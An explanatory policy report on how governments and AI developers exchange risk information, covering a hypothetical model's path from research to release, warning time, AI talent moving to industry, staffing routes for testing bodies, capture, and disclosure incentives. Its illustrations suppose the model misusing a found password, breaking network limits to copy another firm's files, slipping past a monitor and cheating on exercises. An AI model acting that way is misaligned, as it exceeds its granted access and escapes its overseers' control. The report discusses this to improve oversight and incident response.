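# How governments and AI companies exchange knowledge to catch deployment risks early

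## Who knows what as an AI model moves from research to product

AI companies are usually the first to see what a new system can do and where it misbehaves. Governments know more about who might abuse it, and they have legal powers and duties to the public that no company has. The two therefore exchange knowledge about the risks of new systems through research briefings, pre-release tests, threat warnings, incident reports, staff exchanges and private conversations.

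A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains AI models among the most capable of their time. A deployment risk is a possible harm from using an AI system, inside the developer or outside it. The harm may start with a person, such as a criminal who gets the system's help to break into a hospital's network, or with the system itself, as when an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer without a human at each step) does something nobody asked for.

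In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers contrast AI with nuclear technology, where government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the work. Private companies have led modern AI and hold most of the deep technical knowledge of the models, a situation the three call "a public problem in private hands".

Much of the exchange goes through a handful of organisations. The American one is a testing centre at NIST, the federal standards institute in the Commerce Department. It was known until autumn 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the centre's present name, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. The name changed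 after an executive order of 29 September 2026, under which NASA is also revising its vocabulary, according to *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a page NASA has since updated. US federal documents now write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the government, tests leading models before and after their release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the duties that the EU's AI Act places on companies offering general-purpose models, so its questions to them have legal backing. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry body. Its *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit founded in 2023 and funded by its member firms, with a mandate that includes sharing safety and security information.

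### Six stages of one model

Suppose a frontier developer builds a model called Heron. The work begins in research, where a few people at the company find a training method that makes small experimental models much better at long tasks, including searching software for flaws. The evidence of risk is some curves on a chart that perhaps a dozen people have seen. Nearly everything is still easy to change. The company can keep the method to itself, write tests for the worrying skill before training a large model, or drop the idea.

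Acting at this stage is difficult because capability curves are weak evidence and specialists read them badly. Most of the expert virologists in a survey cited by Egan and colleagues expected no AI model to beat a top virology team until after 2030. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. These experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but experts might overestimate it in other cases.

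Training the full-size model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Engineers save copies along the way and test them, so the developer's staff are the first to learn that the skill has carried over, or that Heron cheats on its exercises. At this stage they can still change what the model learns fairly easily. UK AISI reported on 26 October 2026 that filtering the training data was an effective safeguard for protein models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model. The protection might not survive if somebody trained the model further. After the training run ends, the developer has to retrain the model to remove a piece of knowledge, or use filters and refusals to keep users from getting it.

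Training itself can also do harm. Heron practises as an agent, and an agent with a network connection can reach other people's computers long before anyone sells it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The US government has begun to write guidance for this. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. (The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA the civilian agency for cybersecurity.) The three bodies define a "control incident" as significant action that an agent takes without instruction from its operator or an attacker, and that compromises the limits or oversight the operator imposed. The definition covers development, evaluation and use, whether or not the agent affects anyone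 outside.

Next, the developer's employees use Heron for their own coding and experiments, often weeks before customers hear of it. This internal use produces new kinds of evidence, including logs, alarms from monitoring software, and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. One night Heron finds a password in a configuration file and tries it on a system outside its task, but the password has expired. The security team sees this first, if anyone does. If the password had worked on another company's server, that company might have noticed before the developer, which is why NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to open a channel for reports from affected outsiders. At this stage the remedies are still modest, such as narrowing the agent's permissions, cutting its network access, or holding back the release while the developer investigates.

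Outsiders see very little of this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, points out that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, while the risk also depends on how developers use and govern the models internally. A tester using such an interface learns what Heron can do, but not that four hundred of its copies have permission to change the company's code.

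In the fourth stage, the developer gives access to selected customers and security firms and, under voluntary agreements, to government testers. This is the first stage at which people outside the company may discover a problem before the developer does. A security firm gets Heron to ignore its safeguards with a trick the developer had not tried. The developer can still change the safeguards, account checks and release date, and withdrawing the model from thirty partners would cause some embarrassment and a few complaints.

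When Heron goes on general release, thousands of strangers probe it on the first day, and some publish what they find. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can still tighten filters, close accounts or go back to an older version, but if it has published the weights, it has no such control over copies already on other people's machines. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak safeguards for such "irreversible release" among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

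The firmest evidence comes once a model is widely used, and people outside the developer see much of it. Other firms have built Heron into their products, and a bank's fraud team, a hospital or the police may see the damage without knowing that Heron was involved. The developer can see that an account asked odd questions, but rarely what its owner did next. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses depend on is also much harder than closing one account. Who should tell whom is not settled either. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

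### What governments hold

Intelligence agencies know something about how rogue actors intend to use AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recounts that Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, described their interest in AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons in his annual threat update of October 2026. McCallum warned that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). A public speech gives the outline of such knowledge, but the names, the failed attempts and the specific steps where people got stuck stay classified.

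Governments also hold the expertise and data that some tests need. A company cannot lawfully collect nuclear weapons secrets to check whether its model has worked one out. Egan and colleagues report that Anthropic has therefore worked since early 2024 with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which helps assess its models for nuclear risks. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a standing group for this purpose, TRAINS, which by May 2026 had participants from more than ten agencies. UK AISI passes its findings to developers, so that they can fix the problems, and to policymakers and national security partners.

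Victims also go to the police, a regulator or a national cyber agency far more readily than to an AI company they may never have dealt with. An agency that receives forty similar complaints can recognise a campaign, which is hard to see from a single case. Governments can also demand records, search premises, prosecute, and in some places fine a company or order a product off the market. However, the people who understand the models do not hold all of these legal powers. UK AISI is not a regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when official and company assessments disagree.

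A biological example shows why developers and governments need to combine what they know. Suppose that in a developer's trial, 5 percent of novices complete a certain laboratory step unaided and 15 percent complete it with Heron's help. The developer knows that Heron triples the success rate, but not whether the step matters. The result is grave if real groups have failed at that step, but Heron has changed almost nothing if they all failed earlier because they lacked materials. An intelligence agency may know where those groups failed, but not that a model now helps with that step or how often its safeguards fail, so neither side can estimate the risk without the other's information.

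Sometimes a third party also holds part of the relevant knowledge. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that AI protein-design tools could alter toxins so that DNA synthesis companies' screening software missed them. The danger depended on both the tools and the screening. Microsoft worked on patches with industry and government, and some were still incomplete on 1 November 2025, according to Egan and colleagues.

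Developers can recognize some risks without such a meeting. When Heron tries a stolen password, the developer does not need secret intelligence to know that something has gone wrong. The case for exchange is strongest where harm depends on a human adversary or on weaknesses in systems the developer does not run.

### Channels, and three things people confuse

A formal channel is a route for information set up by a law, contract or written agreement. An informal channel rests on personal contact or custom, with no written terms. A formal channel can be voluntary, as CAISI's written testing agreements with developers are. NIST reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The rules of a formal channel can also be kept from the public. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported that officials did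 not publish the rules of a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models.

An informal channel may be as simple as a researcher at the developer phoning a former colleague at UK AISI, or it may involve regular talks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* (2026) allows for briefings in which a company tells an agency about a new capability or early results from its own attack tests, and the two sides decide together what is worth passing on.

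The Forum's main purpose in that paper is to separate three activities that people often run together:

| Activity | When | Direction | Purpose | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continually; no event has to set it off | Several ways | To learn from one another and prevent harm | Companies, researchers, officials |
| Incident reporting | After a defined event, by a deadline | One way, normally from company to authority | To let overseers see what is going wrong | The company that reports; regulators and other overseers |
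| Incident response | At once, when someone has spotted the event | Varies with the case | To stop the damage and repair it | The developer's own teams and the people affected |

A single event can call for response, reporting and sharing, and a company can respond well but omit the other two. If Heron breaks into an outside server, engineers respond by cutting it off within the hour and warning the server's owner. Lawyers report the event by sending the authority a notice within whatever period the law allows. A month later, the security team shares how Heron got past the monitor with its counterparts at other developers.

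The boundary matters most for near misses. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better than formal reports, because a duty to report every odd signal would bury the serious cases and discourage companies from discussing early signs. That worry is reasonable, but a broad duty would bind the firms that fund the Forum, among others, and under voluntary sharing the company that had the near miss decides who hears about it. The Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it runs a sharing arrangement, which its members signed in March 2025, and takes no part in mandatory reporting. The Commons committee lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting as another of Britain's ten gaps.

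### Warning time

Whether a channel works depends a good deal on when the information arrives. Warning time is the number of days between when someone who can act is told of a risk and when others are exposed to it. It is negative if that person is told after the exposure begins.

In an example where the warning time is positive, the developer's testers find on 1 March that Heron can break into a type of control software that water companies use. On 5 March they tell the national cyber agency, which can alert the water companies. Selected partners get Heron on 19 March, and the public gets it on 16 April. The warning time is therefore 14 days before partner access and 42 days before general release. The four days before 5 March do not count because the developer had not yet told anyone outside the company.

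Forty-two days may still be too few. If the water companies need 90 days to install a repair, they will be 48 days short unless the developer postpones the release or blocks the dangerous use in the meantime. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes the related point that finding flaws with AI protects key services only where someone can identify the affected systems and deploy the fixes.

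Warning time can also be negative, as in this case from Heron's weeks of internal use. On 19 January the agent gets past its network limits and copies files from another company's server. The developer's staff find the traces on 2 February and tell that company on 8 February, so the company's warning time is minus 20 days. Better monitoring could have saved up to 14 of those days, and a quicker decision to tell the company could have saved the other six.

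When a developer releases a model's weights without telling officials beforehand, officials can normally test the model only after its release. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with its weights on 16 June 2026, and NIST lists a CAISI assessment done after that release. By then, other people already had copies of the model, including anything dangerous the testers found in it.

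## Why much top AI talent works in industry, and how governments gain access to it

Most people who earn a PhD in AI in North America take their first job in industry. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports that 288 of the new AI PhDs of 2024 in the United States and Canada went to industry, 145 to universities and nine to government. Industry's share was 65 percent, or about 63 percent if the total includes people who were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else.

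*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites the usual source, a 2023 *Science* article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, for the figure that 70 percent of new AI PhDs go directly into industry. The share reached 77 percent in 2022 and has fallen since because universities hired more new PhDs, 145 in 2024 compared with 79 in 2022. Companies hired about the same number, 288 compared with 280. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a brain drain from academia, and it does for people at the start of their careers. But the data cover only first jobs, so someone who takes a two-year university post in 2024 and joins Google in 2026 still counts as an academic.

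Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades using US employment records. By 2019, 68 percent of them worked in industry, up from 48 percent in 2001. The share of university AI researchers who left each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 percent over the 2010s and early 2020s, and about 70 percent of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years. The study defines industry broadly, as every job outside universities and training colleges, including AI research in a hospital. It also identifies researchers by their published papers, so it leaves out engineers who have never published.

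These records end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the evidence for 2026 is mostly individual departures, which cannot give a rate. Zhang's *Top US professors leave in droves for OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI giants* (2026, in Chinese), which relays reporting by The Information, lists Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of Illinois, who both joined Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California, who went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that departures had risen sharply this year and that he expected most colleagues on leave to stay in industry. For comparison, the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites a study by Gofman and Jin that found 211 departures of AI faculty from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 to industry jobs and 62 to start-ups.

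The imbalance is far greater among the models themselves. Stanford HAI reports 95 notable models for 2025, of which companies produced 87, universities one, and companies and universities together five. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation counts, so the list is not exhaustive. Universities, however, publish far more research papers. They wrote 68 percent of AI publications in 2024 and companies under 12 percent, excluding papers with no known affiliation. Companies accounted for 19 of the hundred most-cited papers in 2022 and six in 2024.

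The two pictures fit together because researchers publish less when they move to industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after moving, researchers who left for industry were publishing about 65 percent fewer papers a year, and patenting far more, relative to researchers who moved between universities. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, estimate that moves to top technology firms reduce the number of public AI papers by about 1,000 a year. An official who looks for experts by reading journals will therefore miss many of the people who know most about current models.

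These studies define "top" talent differently. Akcigit and colleagues use the top 1 percent by pay, which is a little circular because industry pays more. Miserocchi and colleagues use acceptance at a leading AI conference, and find that accepted authors are 2 to 6 percentage points more likely than similar rejected ones to join a top firm within three years. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, use citations, and find that highly cited researchers and those in deep learning (the family of methods behind today's models) are more likely to leave academia. Stanford HAI also publishes a data firm's count of "top AI authors and inventors" that includes 220,520 people in the United States alone. None of these measures captures the skill a government tester most needs, which is judging whether a half-trained model is becoming dangerous.

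### What draws them there

The best-supported cause is computing power. The United States houses about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, and private firms own almost 94 percent of that, according to Egan and colleagues. Gonzalez said it would be very hard to give up industry's resources and go back to research with poorly equipped graduate students. The timing of moves also supports this explanation. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, whose performance keeps improving with more data and computing. After that, the yearly rate at which university AI researchers under 40 left for large, long-established firms rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the rate for other firms stayed flat.

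That last result calls for some caution because Akcigit and colleagues define an established firm as one with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years of history. OpenAI and Anthropic do not qualify, and part of the rise may reflect Google, a very large employer, entering the category when it turned 20 in 2018.

Industry pays AI researchers more than universities do, especially at the top. In 2021 the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million a year, and the top 1 percent in universities earned $392,000, both in 2015 dollars. Twenty years earlier the figures were $595,000 and $301,000. The gap is much smaller for ordinary researchers. Between 2011 and 2021 men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, and women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. These figures omit unexercised share options and capital gains, which can be worth more than the salary at a fast-growing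 company. Offers have also grown since then. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. It is hard to say how much of the move to industry is due to pay, because researchers who join a company like Google also gain access to its chips.

Access to data draws even people who do not build models to AI companies. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a reprint from the Washington Post, describes the economists Alexander Imas, who joined Google, and Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, who joined Anthropic. All three had published on the economic effects of advanced AI, and the companies could offer them coveted data as well as better pay. Jones is one of two professors leaving Stanford's business school for the year. Its dean, Sarah Soule, attributed the companies' appeal to computing, data and the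 prospect of a stock-market listing, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Universities cannot close the gap by spending more because, as *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, companies do not offer them such data and computing on comparable terms.

Access to unreleased models also attracts researchers to industry, although the evidence for this is indirect. A researcher who wants to know why a model cheats on its exercises needs the training code and the copies of the model saved during training, early enough for the answer to matter. Developers published no training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Heron's developer had both the code and the saved copies well before any outsider knew the model existed.

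The faster pace of work in industry is the cause with the least direct evidence. OpenAI released 19 of the notable models of 2025, or about one every three weeks. The Linux Foundation describes the Berkeley laboratories that produced Spark and Ray, two widely used data-processing systems, as working on five-year horizons. Some researchers will find the faster pace exciting, but others chose a university because they wanted five years to finish a project.

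Governments face all of these disadvantages and others. The main US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. Staff need security clearance for classified work, which takes a long time to get, and Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, expects the pool of cleared company employees to stay small and confined to US citizens. In 2024, 55 percent of the people who completed US doctorates in AI software and related subjects were not US residents for legal purposes. An agency that requires clearance for every technical post therefore excludes more than half of these graduates.

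### What experts know and documents leave out

Written reports from companies can only partly make up for a government's shortage of experts, because they carry only part of what an expert knows. The rest is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully put into words. In 1974, the sociologist Harry Collins described laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. The design had been published, but Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone. The successful laboratories had all been in contact with people who already had one running.

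Testing an AI model takes a lot of practical experience. Suppose a model called Heron attempts 100 hacking exercises and solves 30, and its developer has decided to delay release if the score reaches 50 percent. The developer reports a score of 30 percent to the government, which is accurate and looks safe. An engineer who has read thousands of such logs notices that 50 of the 70 failures end at exactly the fortieth step, and guesses that the testing software is cutting Heron off. She raises the limit, Heron solves 40 of those 50 exercises, and the score rises to 70 percent. An official who has only the report wouldn't think to ask about the step limit without knowing that such limits exist and that this one looked low.

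Experience also helps people decide which test results to ignore. Every large test produces strange results, such as an answer in the wrong language or a task that Heron solves one day and fails the next. Most of them mean nothing. Reporting them all wastes everyone's time, but a newcomer who reports none may miss a serious one, such as Heron trying somebody else's password. Two people looking at the same screen can decide in ten minutes whether a result matters, while an exchange of memos might take a month.

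This kind of knowledge also goes out of date, so an agency that relies only on permanent hires will gradually fall behind. Someone who left a frontier developer two years ago understands how its staff think, but has never used its current training methods or monitoring tools. Short exchanges can refresh the agency's expertise, but they bring in people who still have ties to the company.

### Ways of bringing expertise into government

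Agencies can hire experts outright, borrow them, or call on them for a few weeks at a time. The US terms below come mostly from federal personnel and ethics law.

| Route | Who pays | How long | What the person may see | Conflict-of-interest rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hiring | The agency | Permanent or fixed term | Whatever the post and clearance allow | Full federal rules, including a ban on salary top-ups from outside |
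| Secondment from a university or non-profit | Either side, or both by agreement | Up to two years, with an extension to four | Whatever the agreement and clearance allow | Main federal rules apply during the stay |
| Secondment from a company to the Defense Department | The company | Up to two years, with an extension to four | No trade secrets or non-public information of commercial value to the home company | Main federal rules apply during the stay |
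| Special government employee | The agency, or nobody | At most 130 days in any 365 | Whatever the task and clearance allow | Ban on matters touching the person's own finances; outside salary allowed |
| Fellowship | A foundation, scientific society or agency | Usually one or two years | Depends on the host; often unclassified work | Depends on the legal status the host gives the fellow |
| US Tech Force | The agency | About two years | Depends on the agency and post | As for other federal employees |
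| National AI Reserve Corps (a proposal) | The agency during a call-up, or the home employer | 130 days a year for special government employees; otherwise open | Material for which the agency has vetted the person in advance | Special-employee rules for some; otherwise open |

Direct hiring gives the agency the strongest claim on a person's loyalty and time, but it also requires the most of the recruit. Federal law bars employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a researcher with shares in a frontier developer must sell them, obtain a waiver or avoid working on that company's models. This may be a bigger obstacle than the salary for researchers whose savings are mostly in such shares.

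Borrowing staff from companies creates a different problem, because the same law also covers the finances of any organisation where an employee has arranged a future job. A researcher on leave from Anthropic who intends to go back could not, without a waiver, help evaluate Anthropic's next model, the one she would understand best. She might be free to work on OpenAI's, but OpenAI would then have to let a rival's employee examine an unreleased product. The Defense Department's exchange deals with this by keeping visitors away from commercially valuable secrets, which protects the rival but removes much of the reason for the visit when the work is model testing. A visitor can still teach officials how to build a test, or read logs from an older model with them.

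CAISI cannot easily use either secondment route to bring in company staff. The general federal scheme covers universities, state and local governments and certain non-profits, but not commercial firms. The Defense Department's exchange is open to the NSA, which is part of that department, but not to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

Special government employees are the most flexible option, because they may keep an outside salary. They can work up to 130 days a year, which is enough for a crisis or a single evaluation but poorly suited to building a team, since the agency is without its expert for nearly two-thirds of the year.

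Fellowships bring in younger people and appeal to small offices because they usually cost the host little. Their funding can be contentious, however. In 2023 Politico reported on AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies whose programme received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and critics objected to the foundation's links with leading AI companies. Even if fellows never meet the donor, an agency that relies on fellowships lets the donor decide which subjects get extra staff.

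The US Tech Force is the largest of the new schemes. The federal personnel office launched it in December 2025 with a plan to place about 1,000 mostly early-career technologists in agencies for two years. Several AI developers are partners and have agreed to consider its members for jobs afterwards. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the personnel office 60 days to expand the scheme's hiring and placement of cybersecurity specialists, who can protect government networks against AI-assisted attacks. The instruction does not mention specialists in training or evaluating models, so it is less help to an agency trying to understand an unreleased model.

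The National AI Reserve Corps is so far only a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, presents it as one way to staff a proposed centre where companies and intelligence agencies would share secret information about threats. The government would vet experts in advance, then activate them as special government employees or through secondments that their employers pay for. The main advantage is speed, because an agency could bring in an expert who is already cleared within days. If clearance takes nine months and a worrying model is due out in six weeks, an agency that starts looking for an expert when the warning arrives can't get one cleared before the release.

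One weak point is that the vetting has to stay current for people the government may never call. Another is that the firms with the best experts would need them most when the government does, because a dangerous model creates work for both. Hersman suggests offering companies liability relief and exemptions from export controls as incentives to take part. She also accepts that wide access to government secrets within AI companies is unrealistic, so she proposes a core of cleared experts, one-off briefings for others, and reports with the most sensitive parts removed.

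### Two testing bodies compared

CAISSI, the US testing centre, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Meta's reported offer to one researcher comes to $62.5 million a year, more than six times the centre's allocation.

If a technical employee costs roughly $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computers, travel or outside contractors. With eight times as much, UK AISI could pay for 160 people and still have half its money for everything else. The American centre makes its budget go further by drawing on other agencies, but it still needs its own staff to explain a model's test results to those agencies' nuclear or biology specialists.

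Britain made recruitment its first task. UK AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million, and its early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs paying up to £145,000, with more than half coming from a special allowance on top of the civil-service salary. That is far less than frontier developers pay and close to the ceiling on the main American government pay scale, so higher pay per person cannot explain much of the gap between UK AISI and its American counterpart. UK AISI can offer a large group of colleagues who do the same kind of work, and it can fund experiments, which matters to people who would otherwise join a company for its computing power.

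The American centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, but replaced him while he was still being onboarded, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). ABC News described him as hired and fired within days. A department official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, took the job and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In early November the centre still had no permanent leader, and other staff had also left.

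Such turnover is especially damaging to a body that depends on voluntary cooperation. A developer that lends an unreleased model wants to know who will see it and whether promises of secrecy will still hold next month. Researchers considering a pay cut want to know whom they will work for. Within four months the centre lost both Burns, who would have brought recent experience from two frontier developers, and Fall, who brought experience of running a large government science programme. It needs people with each kind of experience.

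### Capture and dependence

One objection to these exchanges is that they risk regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture usually happens without bribery. An official who hopes to join a frontier developer next year may avoid writing a harsh report about it, and one who spent five years there may share its view of which risks are serious. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can forbid a release, but a testing body can still be captured. Its staff might choose an easier test, accept a company's explanation of an odd result, or call a finding "moderate" when another tester would call it "severe".

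Evidence from other regulators is mixed. In a 2015 study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, deHaan and colleagues found that those who later joined firms defending companies had on average been tougher enforcers, apparently because winning cases advertised their skill. Some results for lawyers based in Washington suggested the opposite. The incentive to be tough may not carry over to AI testing. Future employers can see the cases a lawyer wins, but most findings about unreleased models stay confidential and CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, so testers get little credit outside their agency for being strict.

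Universities used to supply people who could check the work of both governments and AI companies. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society may lose the expertise to govern what the companies build as professors and students leave universities. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have let established professors keep part-time university posts, though the professors who spoke to Fortune (2025) disagreed about whether such arrangements are becoming rarer. A government that wants a professor's independent opinion now also has to ask about shares, leaves of absence and consulting income.

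Those who favour exchanges reply that an agency without experts is easier to capture. It cannot design its own tests, so it has to use the company's and trust the company's account of the results. The company's view can then prevail even if few of its employees join the agency. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and key FAA staff did not properly understand the flight-control software that later contributed to two fatal crashes.

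The reply is the stronger argument on present evidence, particularly for the United States. Nine new AI PhDs entered government in a year across two countries, which is too few to staff even one serious testing body, so governments that refused to hire people with industry experience would mostly have to do without AI experts. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. Whatever its motive, whether it wants a friendly overseer or competent testers, a larger budget would help the centre test competently.

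An agency also needs money to make conflict-of-interest rules workable, because it must have enough staff to cover for those who step aside. Suppose an agency has five people who can judge hacking tests, and three of them used to work for the developer whose model is being tested. If all three must step aside, two people have to do the whole evaluation, and the agency will be tempted to grant waivers. With 40 such people, it could exclude the three with little effect on the evaluation. Longer bans on returning to industry would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they would also make recruitment harder. A researcher who can return to a frontier developer after a year in government is much more likely to come than one who must wait three.

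## Why companies share or withhold what they find, and what the law changes

In theory, a company may reveal bad news about its product even when no law requires it to. Grossman (1981) explained why in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, using the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He may not lie, and anyone can check his label later by opening the box, but he can say as little as he likes. If he leaves the label blank, buyers assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". They take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. He therefore gains nothing from a vague label and writes the true number.

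Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can hide any of them but cannot falsify them. Milgrom also had in mind a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. The firm discloses everything if disclosure costs nothing and the regulator can detect that something is missing. The regulator then adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the firm left out is very bad.

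Suppose officials know that every developer runs the same well-known hacking test. Heron's developer publishes its scores on nine other tests but leaves that one out. Officials would assume the worst about the missing score, so the developer would do better to publish it unless it was the worst possible. A law against lying would then be enough, without one requiring disclosure.

Companies often act as if they can withhold information without customers assuming the worst. In 1998 the US restaurant trade association fought a rule that made restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades. If customers already assumed a missing grade was a bad one, the rule would have changed nothing, and the association would have had no reason to fight it.

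One explanation is that disclosure can hurt the company, for example by helping a competitor. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia worked out the consequences in 1983, and the apples can illustrate them. Suppose that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely and that labelling a box costs the seller the price of ten apples. A seller with 20 apples who labels his box has the price of ten left after paying for the label. If buyers know that only boxes with fewer than 20 go unlabelled, they expect ten apples in an unlabelled box and pay for ten, so he earns the same whether he labels it or not. Sellers with more than 20 apples therefore label their boxes, and sellers with fewer don't. Buyers pay the right price on average, but they can't tell an unlabelled box of 19 apples from an empty one.

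Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also keep quiet about things that would not help a competitor, such as their forecast of the year's earnings. One answer is that outsiders don't know whether the manager has a forecast. Suppose labels are free again, but one apple seller in 16 has lost count and has nothing to write. About a fifth of the other sellers have counted fewer than 20 apples, and they leave their boxes blank too. A quarter of the blank boxes then come from sellers who lost count, and these hold 50 apples on average. The rest hold ten on average. Buyers therefore expect 20 apples in a blank box, so a seller who has counted fewer gains by leaving the box blank.

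Dye's problem is probably the more serious one for AI, because officials often don't know which tests a developer has run, and many tests give unclear results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product test is occasionally inconclusive. When the test shows that the product is poor, the seller keeps quiet, and buyers can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive. A developer can likewise keep quiet about a trial that suggests Heron helps novices with a dangerous task.

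Governments could reduce the problem by making developers list every test they have run, even without the results. Officials would then know when a result was missing, which meets Milgrom's second condition. A developer could still avoid listing a worrying test by not running it, so the rule would also have to name some tests that every developer must run.

The models also depend on the listener being able to act on silence, as apple buyers do when they pay less for an unlabelled box. Officials at UK AISI cannot stop a release, so they can do little more than suspect the worst. A government department deciding whether to buy access to Heron has much more leverage, because it can refuse to sign until it sees the missing score.

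Many statements about safety are also impossible to check. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and "Heron is safe" is no more precise. He suggests that the seller can offer a warranty instead. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, and they become suspicious of a seller who won't guarantee it against breakdown. A developer could similarly promise to pay for certain harms. This would work for an outage or a deleted database, but less well for a fraud or a break-in whose victim never learns that Heron was involved.

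### A rule for a single finding

Suppose a company has found a possible risk and is deciding whether to tell the government. If it considers only its own interests, it tells when

p × a × F + R > K

Here p is the chance that the risk is real, and a is the share of the harm that early notice would avoid. F is the company's own loss if the harm happens. R is what the company gets in return for telling, such as intelligence about the same attackers, and K is what it loses by telling, through lawyers' time, delay, bad publicity and possible penalties.

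Suppose, with invented numbers, that Heron's developer suspects the model can defeat a login system used by many hospitals. It puts p at 0.1 and a at 0.5, and expects to lose $200 million itself if the attack happens. Telling would therefore save it an expected 0.1 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $10 million, and bring back useful information worth $2 million. Because telling would cost $20 million, more than the $12 million total benefit, the developer stays silent.

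The total harm, including what hospitals and patients would suffer, is $2 billion. Early notice would avoid an expected 0.1 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $100 million, of that harm. The developer still saves a net $8 million by staying silent, because it would bear only a tenth of the loss.

The developer would tell if K fell below $12 million, if F rose above $360 million, or if it became more than 18 percent sure that the risk was real. Waiting for more evidence could make it that sure, but would also use up warning time. Suppose that after another month of tests p has risen from 0.1 to 0.3, but a has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 because the hospitals no longer have time to change their login systems. Although the developer is now three times as sure of the danger, its gain from telling has dropped from $12 million to $8 million.

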